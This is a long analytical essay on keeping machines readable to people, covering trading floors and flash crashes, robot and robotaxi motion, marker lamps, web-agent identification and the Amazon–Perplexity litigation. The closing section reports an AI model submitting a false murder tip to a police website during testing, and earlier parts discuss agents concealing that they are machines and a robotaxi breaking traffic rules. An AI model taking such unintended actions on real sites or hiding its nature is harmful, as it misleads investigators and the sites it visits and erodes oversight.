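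Some algorithms sell faster when trading volume rises, on the assumption that higher volume means more buyers. On most days that assumption is reasonable. Suppose an algorithm aims to sell one contract for every ten that change hands. If fast traders double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the algorithm sells twice as fast, although no new buyer has appeared. On 6 May 2010, the fast traders' volume reached 140,000 contracts, and the algorithm increased its sales. The fast traders then reached their risk limits and withdrew. With few real offers left in the order books, some well-known companies' shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

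The NYSE's floor did much better than the fully electronic exchanges. When prices crossed the threshold, trading there slowed to a human pace, and brokers ran to the market makers' posts to compare what they knew. None knew of any news that could explain the fall. Procter & Gamble's shares fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 on the floor. Other exchanges later cancelled about 15,000 trades as obvious errors, while the floor cancelled none.

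The floor also handled a larger share of trading than usual during the worst half hour, so it didn't avoid bad trades by staying out of the market. NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange with the same owner, did have to cancel trades. Beunza and Millo conclude that the people on the floor made the difference, because they could judge that the prices were unreal and had a duty to keep trading.

Some of these figures come from a letter by the exchange's own lawyer, though the official report confirms the pattern of cancellations. The comparison also can't separate the effect of human judgement from that of the pause that allowed it, since an electronic exchange that had stopped for a minute might have avoided the absurd prices too. When one exchange slows down, urgent orders can go to the others and make matters worse there.

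According to *What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?*, markets have recovered from every flash crash within minutes because people could tell that algorithms had malfunctioned and that the economy hadn't changed.

### The day the floor closed

Ten years later, the NYSE had an unplanned flag day. On 18 March 2020 its owner announced that it would close the trading floor because employees had tested positive for COVID-19, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). From 23 March, all trading was electronic. Sweden had spent four years preparing to change sides of the road, but the exchange needed only five days. Its computers already handled ordinary trading, so it could run with or without the floor, just as Swedish buses with doors on both sides could run on either side of the road.

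The closure came during a market collapse. Prices had fallen fast enough to trigger repeated automatic trading halts, as Chappell (2020) reported. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after the closure would therefore mostly measure the effects of the pandemic.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, dealt with this by comparing NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. If the average spread rose from 5 cents to 9 on the NYSE and from 5 to 8 on Nasdaq, the method would attribute three cents of the NYSE increase to the pandemic and the remaining cent to the closure. It assumes that the two groups of shares would otherwise have moved together, which is a strong assumption for a month when the pandemic was helping some industries and ruining others.

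The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that closing the trading floor widened spreads and increased pricing errors by 2 to 6 percent. That increase is relative to the error, not the share price, so a 10-cent error would become at most 10.6 cents. People still improved the market after machines had taken over most of the work, but the market kept functioning without them.

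The floor then reopened in two steps, which helped the researchers investigate why people mattered. About 80 floor brokers, a quarter of the total, returned on 26 May, according to SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*. The market makers stayed away, and the opening and closing auctions remained electronic (NYSE, 2020). Some market makers returned on 17 June and could run auctions by hand again, but they could not accept spoken bids, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020).

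| From | Floor brokers | Market makers | Opening and closing auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020 | None on the floor | Remote | Electronic |
| 26 May 2020 | About 80 | Remote | Electronic |
| 17 June 2020 | Reduced numbers | Some on the floor | By hand for some shares |

Brogaard and colleagues conclude from these differences that people who meet face to face pass on useful information that algorithms lack. This fits Beunza and Millo's observation of a broker asking for advice before placing an order. One of the researchers adds that clients can give a broker some freedom over when to trade. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes an earlier draft in which the effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, where trading is most complicated.

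*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020), another study of the same closure, found that the closing auction improved without the floor. In the last minutes of the day, exchanges publish a running estimate of the closing price and of how many shares will trade. These estimates were more accurate while the floor was closed. The shares matched by 3:55 p.m. rose from 56 percent of the final volume to 84 percent, and the error in the estimated price at that time fell by about 31 percent. Both improvements disappeared when the floor reopened.

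The reason is that floor brokers could add or cancel special orders until seconds before 4:00, while ordinary traders had to submit their closing orders by 3:50. The public estimates left out these special orders until 3:55, so everyone else was bidding without knowing what a large group of traders intended. Hu and Murphy estimate that the exchange earned an extra $52 million to $101 million in fees from these orders in 2018, which gave it a good reason to keep them.

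The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Brogaard and colleagues looked at spreads and pricing errors across the market, while Hu and Murphy looked at how well outsiders could predict the closing auction. The auction got worse again on 26 May, when the brokers and their special orders returned but the market makers were still working from home. This suggests that the late orders caused the trouble, rather than human judgement. An exchange could keep people on the floor for their judgement and still hold them to the same deadline as everyone else.

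### Slowing a market down

Exchanges have three main ways to limit the advantage of speed, and they differ in how much they help people.

A trading halt stops trading for a set time when prices move too far, giving people minutes to look for news, find errors and decide what a share is worth. The NYSE uses five-minute halts for single shares and then reopens them with an auction. According to its *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021), the reopening prices were better when market makers were back on the floor, though the exchange sells floor trading and so has an interest in that finding. Halts leave ordinary trading at machine speed and bring people back only when something has gone wrong. People who rarely trade by hand may be out of practice by then. The NYSE's opening and closing auctions give its market makers daily practice, which Beunza and Millo compare to soldiers training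 in peacetime.

A speed bump briefly delays incoming orders. If traders can still update their standing offers immediately, a dealer has time to change an outdated price before a faster trader takes it. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2018) found narrower spreads, more standing orders and fewer flickering prices after one market introduced a speed bump, according to the bibliography *High Frequency Trading* (2019). Speed bumps help slower machines compete with faster ones, and people benefit from the narrower spreads, but the delay is usually a tiny fraction of a second, too short for a person to react.

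A batch auction collects orders for a fixed interval and then matches them at one price. Suppose three buyers offer $10.05, $10.03 and $10.00 for 100 shares each, and three sellers ask $9.98, $10.02 and $10.06. The exchange can match two buyers with two sellers at $10.02, regardless of who ordered first. Hu and Murphy cite theoretical work in which frequent auctions improve a market by making traders compete on price rather than speed.

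Whether people can keep up depends on the length of the batch interval. If news arrives at a random moment during an interval of *T* seconds and a person needs *r* seconds to respond, the probability of responding within the same batch is 1 − *r*/*T*, or zero if *r* is longer than *T*. A person who reacts in one second has no chance in batches of a second or less, a 90 percent chance in ten-second batches and a 98 percent chance in one-minute batches. If people need 30 seconds to confer, as they did in the old floor auctions, the chance is only 50 percent even in one-minute batches. The batches economists usually have in mind last a fraction of a second, which would end the race between machines but would not help people keep up.

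Longer batches would make investors wait for each trade while prices elsewhere moved on. It makes more sense to slow trading at the moments that need judgement, as the NYSE did in 2008, than to hold the whole market to human speed.

### Slower machines that think alike

Most of the programs in these studies are fast and follow narrow rules. The newest trading data is from 2021, before agents built on large language models became common, so the studies can't show what such agents have changed by 2026. These agents may not fit the pattern of ever faster trading. An agent that spends ten seconds reading a company's announcement is slower than a person reacting to a price, so it would lose the same speed races that people lose.

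Crowding could still be a problem at that slower pace. In Johnson and colleagues' model, prices swing widely when many traders share few strategies, and speed matters only because very fast programs have to be simple. Thousands of investors who ask the same model what to do about a falling share might get much the same advice and sell together, much as robotaxis with the same software can misread the same cones. Trading halts would give people time to notice, but a speed bump would not help because these agents would not rely on trading quickly.

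## How a machine should move so that people can read it

If machines will share streets with people for decades, they should keep the human habits that help others predict what they will do. A pedestrian at a crossing often has only a second or two to judge whether an approaching car will stop, and can't halt traffic to work out what the machines are doing, the way an exchange can halt trading. The habits that help aren't always obvious, and some of them break the law.

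### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a movement can be easy to read. A movement is legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and with confidence. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

Both definitions assume that people expect efficient movement. If *C* is the cost of a path, such as its length or the effort it takes, then:

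- the predictability of a path is exp(−*C*), which is highest for the cheapest path to the goal;
- an observer who has seen part of a path gives each possible goal a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−*D*), where *D* is the detour the path would involve if that were the goal (the cost so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest way to go there from the start);
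- the legibility of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with early moments counting for more.

Suppose two cups stand 6 units apart and a robot's hand starts 4 units in front of the midpoint, so each cup is 5 units away. The observer judges paths by their length and initially thinks either cup equally likely. If the hand heads straight for the right-hand cup, the observer is 69 percent sure of the goal after the first unit of travel. If the hand first moves one unit to the right and then heads for the cup, the observer is 77 percent sure after that first unit. But the whole path is then 5.47 units long instead of 5, which makes it only 62 percent as predictable as the direct path.

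When the cups are almost touching, a straight reach is still perfectly predictable, but nobody can tell which cup the hand is going for until it arrives. If the hand swings wide of the right-hand cup and then comes back to it, its goal is legible almost at once, though someone who already knew the goal would wonder why it took that route.

Exaggeration soon stops helping. If the hand in the example moves sideways for three units before turning, it travels 7 units in all, and after those three units the observer is about 96 percent sure, the same as with the direct path. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in tests with novices that exaggeration improved legibility up to a limit, beyond which the movement confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. Within such limits, the benefits seem to be practical. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*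 (Dragan, 2015) reported that legible and predictable motion tended to improve both performance and people's trust in a task that people and a robot did together.

The same trade-off applies to cars. A car travelling at 10 metres per second can stop comfortably by braking at 2 m/s² over the last 25 metres. If it starts 50 metres out and brakes half as hard, a pedestrian gets the first sign 2.5 seconds sooner, but the car stops 2.5 seconds later. It may recover that time if the pedestrian crosses early enough that it never has to stop. Gentle braking is also harder to see, so a car might do better to slow noticeably at first and then ease off.

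### Braking as a signal

Pedestrians already judge cars mainly by how they move. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications, describes slowing, stopping and edging forward as pedestrians' main source of information. Early trials with a driver hidden in the seat suggest that people largely rely on the same cues when nobody seems to be driving.

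Pedestrians learn more from a car's early braking if the car rarely brakes early when it isn't going to yield. Suppose a car brakes early 90 percent of the time when it will yield and 20 percent of the time when it won't, and the pedestrian starts from even odds. After seeing the car brake early, the pedestrian can be 82 percent sure that it will yield (0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)).

Suppose a more cautious car also brakes early 60 percent of the time when it won't yield, perhaps because it can't tell whether someone at the kerb wants to cross or is waiting for a bus. The pedestrian's certainty falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. The car yields as often as before, but its extra braking makes braking a less reliable sign that it will yield. Someone who steps out only when at least 80 percent sure would cross in front of the first car but wait for the second, and the pedestrian and the second car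 may then each wait for the other to move.

Other cues can make up for the cautious car's weak braking signal only slowly. The pedestrian would need four independent hints that weak to be as sure as they would be after one clear hint from the first car. In practice the hints wouldn't be independent, since a car that brakes out of doubt is likely to creep and hesitate out of doubt too.

A manufacturer could improve the signal by making the car better at recognising who wants to cross, so that it brakes for fewer people who don't. It could also have the car always let someone cross once it has braked early for them. The car would lose a few seconds at each false alarm, but early braking would again be a reliable sign that it will yield. The car should still brake for a real hazard, whatever a bystander might conclude.

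### Learning the rules from a keyboard game

Yielding depends partly on unwritten habits. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to learn these habits from people playing a computer game and give them to machines. They recorded 3,456 games between pairs drawn from 96 people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that crossed. Players could change only their speed, using two keys, and each game lasted about six seconds.

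Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 were gone. Whoever crossed first gained 50. In a collision, both players lost all their points, and the car received a penalty of 100 points and the pedestrian 150. In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In the worst games without a crash, both sped up and then slowed down before one crossed.

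Yang and colleagues compared the good games with the bad ones and arrived at three principles.

*Outcome predictability* means that both players can see early on who will go first. In Dragan's terms this is closer to legibility, since the players don't know each other's plans. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate, from the most recent second of play, how likely it was that the pedestrian would go first, the car would go first, or the two would collide. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a 90 percent chance and the others 5 percent each. They added up the entropy over each game and found that the total was typically below 5.27 in good games.

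*Value alignment* means that one player pushes ahead while the other gives way. Each player gets an angle between 0° (purely selfish) and 90° (purely generous), and in good games the two angles add up to about 90°, such as 20° and 70°. The total might be 40° if both players race ahead, or 140° if both hang back. The researchers calculated the angles from the players' speeds, so a player who is slow because they aren't paying attention counts as generous.

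*Advantage awareness* means that the player with the better starting position or speed goes first. The researchers checked this by comparing how often the car went first from different starts. Even from equal starts, the car went first more often than the pedestrian, which they attribute to the car's smaller penalty for a crash.

They then tested five fairly small language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models were too slow to play live, so each took over from a human player at 6,924 recorded moments and chose speeds for the next two seconds, while the opponent's recorded movement carried on unchanged. With only a description of the task, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama raised the estimated risk of collision without getting through first more often. Doubao got through first more often but at a higher risk, and GPT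 was safer than people but yielded too much.

Asking the models to predict the opponent's next move hardly helped, and telling them to fear collisions made them overcautious. When the researchers put the three principles into the instructions, the DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models had a lower collision risk than people and went first about as often. Doubao's model went first more often than people without a higher collision risk, while GPT's was still somewhat overcautious.

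For live play, the team trained small, fast networks to copy the DeepSeek model's choices under each set of instructions. Another 24 people played against these networks, believing that their opponents might be human. Games with the network trained on the three principles produced nearly four times the joint score of games with the one trained on the bare description, and 43 percent more than games between two people, who averaged about 42 points each, or 84 together. The table gives approximate points per game, calculated from the ratios that Yang and colleagues report.

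| Instructions behind the network | Machine | Person | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the task only | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Predict the other player first | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Avoid collisions above all | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| The three principles | 52 | 68 | 120 |

The second row is a warning, because a machine that predicted its opponent earned more than people usually did, while the person playing against it earned less. With the three principles, the person gained even more than the machine did.

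Still, most of the improvement came from avoiding crashes. The instruction to avoid collisions raised the joint score from about 31 to 107, and the principles added only another 12 percent. The DeepSeek model received running values for the entropy and both players' angles only when it followed the principles, so better information may explain part of that 12 percent. The human pairs are also a weak benchmark, because the researchers paid those players by rank, which gave each one a reason to want the others to score badly.

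One of the instructions let the car behave more assertively because a crash was worse for the pedestrian. This would be hard to defend on a real street, since it effectively gives priority to whoever is more dangerous. But a machine does need some rule for breaking ties. Two copies of the same network scored worse against each other without advantage awareness, since identical players with no rule for who goes first tend to make the same move. Two robotaxis from one company could have the same problem at a narrow gap. Letting the first to arrive go first would solve it without disadvantaging pedestrians.

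A keyboard game also leaves out much of what people use to read each other. The players couldn't turn their heads or lean forward, and no second car or child ever appeared. They lost only points when they guessed wrong. The study gives some reason to think that a machine can be safe without being timid, but a robotaxi company would have to show that on real streets.

### "Confidently assertive"

Waymo has been making its taxis drive less timidly so that it can expand in San Francisco, where the streets are busy and cars that are too passive get in everyone's way. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley in late 2025 that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". One regular passenger used to avoid taking the taxis downtown after spending several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture, but she now uses them there.

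Assertive driving could make the taxis easier to read. A car that no longer slows for everyone at the kerb gives fewer false signals, which moves it from the 60 percent case in the braking example back towards the 20 percent one. Other drivers also have less to gain by pushing in front of it, as some do with cautious robotaxis.

But assertive driving isn't always easy to read. At a four-way stop in Pacific Heights, a Waymo set off at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and a few seconds later it changed lanes without signalling. Signalling doesn't slow a car down, so an assertive car has no reason to skip it. Elsewhere, a man on a crosswalk had just cleared the front of a Waymo when it began to accelerate. He was startled, and guessed correctly that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Many human drivers also accelerate that soon, but he had learned to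 expect gentler driving from a Waymo.

Some of the new behaviour may have been illegal. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. They pulled the car over and spoke to a Waymo employee through the car's speaker. They couldn't write a ticket because California police had no power to cite a car without a driver, though the law was about to change. Another resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign, but Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop.

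### Copying habits that break the law

Many human drivers roll through stop signs, whether or not that taxi did. The case for letting machines copy them is that people anticipate what drivers usually do, which isn't always what the law requires. On a quiet street, the driver behind may expect the car in front to slow down, check for traffic and continue without stopping. A full stop is then legal but unpredictable in Dragan's sense.

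Obeying every rule is also sometimes impossible. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck that blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. The law forbids drivers from crossing the line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic. A human driver would go around the truck, and now Waymo's cars do too.

A company, however, decides for every car at once whether to roll through stop signs. Suppose each of Waymo's nearly 4,500 vehicles passes 100 stop signs a day, and rolling through adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash each time. The fleet would cause an extra crash about every three weeks, while a single driver who did the same would cause one about every 270 years and could honestly believe the habit was harmless.

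The people a stop sign protects are often the ones who have the most trouble judging a car's movement. A blind pedestrian may listen for the car to stop, and a child may not notice that it is still rolling. If cars routinely slow down at stop signs without stopping, slowing becomes a less reliable sign that a car will stop, just as it does when cars brake needlessly. A resident who rolls through stop signs told Bindley that she wouldn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but that she didn't entirely trust it to judge the risk.

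The argument for copying seems right about the delivery truck, because no lawful option lets traffic move. A company could describe that exception in advance and ask the regulator to approve it. The argument seems wrong about the stop sign, where obeying the law takes only a couple of seconds. The fear that drivers will run into a car that stops unexpectedly has little support so far, since other vehicles rear-end Waymo's cars less often than they rear-end cars driven by people. The argument seems weaker still for the San Bruno U-turn, because the taxi could have turned somewhere else. If a city thinks a rule is pointless on its quiet streets, it can change the rule for everyone, which is better than letting a company decide when to ignore it.

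### Displays on the outside of the car

A machine could make it obvious that it is a machine and show what it is about to do, instead of moving like a careful human driver. Designers have tried light strips, text, animated eyes and crosswalks projected onto the road. In principle, such a display could be a much better signal than braking. If it lit up 90 percent of the time when the car was going to yield and only 1 percent of the time when it wasn't, a pedestrian who saw it could be 99 percent sure that the car would yield.

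Trials support this less clearly than the arithmetic does. Displays tend to give clear benefits in virtual reality, but according to Tran and colleagues, results with physical prototypes are mixed, and those trials often rely on people's ratings instead of their behaviour. Only 10 of the publications they reviewed focused on real deployments or on-road testing, and far more dealt with pedestrians (424) than with drivers (73) or cyclists (51). Virtual reality may make displays seem more effective than they are, because there is less else to look at and nobody can get hurt.

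Researchers broadly agree that a display should describe what the car is doing and not tell people what to do. "Stopping" is true for everyone who sees it, but "Walk" could be dangerous advice for a second pedestrian, or for the first one if another car is coming in the next lane. Researchers still disagree about whether displays are needed. Supporters argue that displays can replace eye contact and show things that movement can't. Critics reply that people already judge a car mainly by its movement, that displays compete for limited attention, and that people may come to rely on them too much.

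Companies have mostly chosen simple designs. Tran and colleagues found no widely used displays on cars from the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai, which communicate mainly through movement. Waymo put a lighted dome on the roof in 2020 to help passengers find their car. By 2023 the dome also showed symbols when a pedestrian was crossing or a passenger was getting in or out, and it could warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Existing law also limits what companies can display. American and Canadian rules restrict the colours and flashing patterns of outside lamps, and a UN regulation allows cars to project only white symbols onto the road.

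### Marker lamps

A marker lamp is the simplest of these signals, because it shows only that the automated system is driving. Suppose half the cars on a street have human drivers whose braking is 82 percent reliable, and the other half are cautious machines whose braking is 60 percent reliable. If people can't tell the two apart, they can be only 69 percent sure of any braking car, so the machines make the human drivers harder to read too. With a lamp on the machines, people could again be 82 percent sure of the human drivers, and they would know to be more careful with the machines. In the coordination game's terms, the lamp helps people act as translators, who need to recognise which convention the other party is using.

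The benefit disappears if people can read the machines' driving as easily as they read human driving. The lamp also doesn't show which company's software is driving, and cars from different companies may behave quite differently.

Police and emergency crews have their own reasons to want marker lamps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a September 2026 proposal to a UN task force, which gives enforcement, a clear path for emergency vehicles and public acceptance as reasons for the lamps. TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) reports that several experts at a 2025 UN meeting wanted the lamps to be visible from all sides so that pedestrians could use them too.

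Turquoise, or cyan, is the favoured colour because no other vehicle light uses it. In 2026 the law on it was moving in different directions:

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Draft rule would allow steady cyan lamps but not require them |
| China | Ministry reportedly told carmakers to stop fitting turquoise lamps |
| UN vehicle rules | First draft under discussion; countries could still ban the lamps |

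The American draft, published in October, would allow a car four to eight lamps, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side, according to Potter in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps would light only while the system was driving and nobody had to watch the road, and they couldn't flash. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps in California and Nevada from 2023 to 2025.

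After Li Auto introduced the lamps in China in 2022, they spread to most brands there. Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) relays a report that the industry ministry ordered carmakers to stop, because a national standard permits only white, yellow, amber and red. Road users had also complained that the lamps were too bright, and some sat at eye level. The ministry still had to decide what to do about hundreds of thousands of cars already on the road.

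The UN's vehicle forum adopted a general framework for automated driving in June 2026, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). Japan had wanted the lamp rule ready by then, but the UN's lighting group saw only a first draft in October. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The September version of *ADS marker lamps* (2026), by GTB, an international group of lighting experts, proposes blue-green lamps that come on automatically and includes a tentative clause that lets countries prohibit them. Under another proposal, the lamps would light only in countries that require them. They could then go out at a border while the car was still driving itself, and a visitor from a country where the lamps are compulsory might assume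 that a person was driving.

Optional lamps have a similar weakness. If a third of cars drive themselves and half of those carry lamps, then one in five unlit cars still drives itself. People could trust that a car with a lit lamp was driving itself, but would learn little from a missing one. Turn signals began as optional additions to hand signals and became useful to everyone once the law standardised them. The law may need to standardise marker lamps too.

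### Whether marking invites exploitation

The main worry about marker lamps is that they would show impatient drivers which cars are sure to give way. This is reasonable, since people in several experiments cooperated less with partners they knew to be machines. At least one carmaker has planned for hostile pedestrians. Tran and colleagues describe a General Motors patent for a car that warns such pedestrians, then drives around them, and can notify the authorities.

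A lamp would probably change little for robotaxis, because their roof sensors and company colours already identify them as automated. It would matter more for private cars, which can look ordinary while they drive themselves. Their owners may well want to leave the lamps off if other drivers start cutting in front of them, and the American draft would let carmakers omit the lamps.

The review of 620 publications mentions exploitation only in passing, so the size of the problem is mostly guesswork. With the regulator's permission, a carmaker could measure it by fitting lamps to a few hundred private cars and switching them on for randomly chosen weeks. If other drivers cut in noticeably more often while the lamps were on, the worry would be justified. Pedestrians' behaviour in the same weeks would show whether the lamps helped them. It would be worth running the test for a year or more, because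 people would need time to learn what the lamps mean and how cars fitted with them drive.

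## Identity, readable messages and human pace for software agents

People can recognize a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof even if it has no marker lamp, but a software agent may give no outward sign that it is a machine. To the people who run a website, an agent's page requests, completed forms and orders can look exactly like a person's. An agent could make up for this by saying what it is, writing its messages in language people can read, and slowing down at important moments so that someone can step in. All three habits have drawbacks, which often fall on someone other than the person who benefits.

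### How a site recognises an agent

The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is to put its name in the User-Agent, a short label that every browser sends with each request. However, anyone else can use the same name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that the label also affects how pages display, so an agent that works through Chromium, the software underneath Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium.

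A site can also check the internet address a request comes from against a list that the agent's operator publishes. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address may identify the cloud provider rather than the operator. An operator could share a password with each site, but it couldn't arrange this with every site on the web, and passwords become harder to replace and keep safe as more sites hold them.

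Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose signed requests instead, under the name Web Bot Auth:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few details, such as the site's address and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, usually along with the web address of the public key.
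4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A match shows that someone holding the private key signed those details.

An eavesdropper could copy a signed request and try to send it again, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and include a random number that the agent never reuses. A site can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature.

The signature identifies the operator, but it doesn't show that a customer approved the purchase or that the information in the form is true. The draft also forbids keys tied to individuals, so that sites can't use them to track people across the web.

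The *Web Bot Auth* working group at the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, intends its methods for sites that mainly serve people. The IETF planned to send the main specifications for approval in April 2026, but Meunier and Major's text was still a draft in June.

### Why an agent might hide

An operator has little reason to sign requests if signing gets its agent blocked. Suppose a shop detects and turns away 30 percent of the agents that pose as people, so the other 70 percent get in. Signing is the operator's better choice if the shop admits every agent that identifies itself, but posing as a person is better if the shop blocks them all. Blocking them therefore leaves the shop knowing less about its traffic.

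Web Bot Auth carries risks besides blocking. One of its stated purposes is to let sites offer people and machines different levels of service, which could mean a fast queue for agents or higher prices for them. A few large companies could also end up deciding which agents count as respectable. Meunier and Major mention a public list of trusted keys as one option and acknowledge that somebody would have to control who gets onto it.

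In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for sites to admit wanted bots and limit their requests without tying any request to a particular sender. It would work a little like a cinema ticket, which shows that the holder may enter but not who the holder is. This would suit an agent reading news pages on someone's behalf, but it would suit a bank transfer much less well because the bank needs to know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

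Even if signing became common, an unsigned request could still come from an agent. Optional marker lamps on cars have the same weakness. Requiring every visitor to prove that they are human would solve this, but people would lose their anonymity, which seems a large sacrifice for keeping out shopping assistants.

### Amazon and Perplexity

On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a user's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

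On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts because Amazon hadn't authorised it, whether or not the customers had. The order never took effect. An appeals court paused it that month, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who was using Amazon's computers, because the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Comet browser runs on the shopper's own machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded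 that the assistant was a tool and that the shopper was the one accessing Amazon. They rejected the claim under California's equivalent law for the same reason.

They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, and the Knight First Amendment Institute had also argued against Amazon's reading.

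The ruling is narrow. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company contacted the site directly, might be treated differently. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case went back to the lower court.

As a side effect, the ruling gives the most protection to agents that work through the shopper's own browser, which are also the hardest to tell from the shopper. Signing requests is also harder for these agents. A company can guard a private key on its own servers, but an assistant on a laptop needs either a copy of the key, which the laptop's owner might extract, or a fresh signature from the company for every request.

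On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use those details without seeing them. By 24 September Amazon was planning to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

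Amazon wants agents to operate openly and shops to be allowed to refuse them. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works if the agent is a business standing between the shop and its customer, but the shop has much less reason to object if the agent is more like a friend sent out with a shopping list. Courts haven't settled which it is, and the answer may depend on whether the agent's company takes a commission or steers people towards particular products.

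The demand for openness is the stronger of the two. A shop that can recognise agents can slow them down when the site is busy and trace an order that went wrong. But if a shop requires agents to identify themselves and then bans them, every agent has a reason to hide. A workable arrangement would probably give a declared agent the same access as the logged-in customer it acts for, within a reasonable rate of requests. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, says that site owners need to be able to shut out attackers but tend to claim more control than that, and that people can't be expected to research whether they have permission to visit every site.

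### Duties to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

The duty fits a chatbot that answers a customer's questions but fits a shopping agent poorly, because the agent's user already knows it is a machine and it may be dealing only with a web server. If the agent emails a landlord to ask about a flat, the landlord has a much stronger claim to be told. An agent that writes to strangers could say in its first line that it is a machine. Some strangers would then ignore it, as people often do with automated mail, and its user might lose the flat to someone whose agent didn't disclose this. A rule that binds every agent avoids that disadvantage.

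Financial markets have had labels for longer. MiFID II, the European markets law that took effect in January 2018, requires trading firms to flag algorithm-generated orders. The exchange must be able to tell which algorithm produced an order and who initiated it, and must give regulators that information on request.

MiFID II doesn't require the exchange to show the label to other traders before they trade. The label is meant to let regulators reconstruct what happened, which they couldn't do from the unlabelled American price data in the flash-crash studies. Hiding the label from other traders also keeps them from picking out machines to exploit, which is a worry people have about marker lamps. A website could similarly record signatures without changing the page or the price.

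### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a series of such cases, in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

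Anthropic described the impact of these cases as minimal. That seems fair for one tip in a spam folder, but a detective who believed a false tip could spend days on it or question an innocent person.

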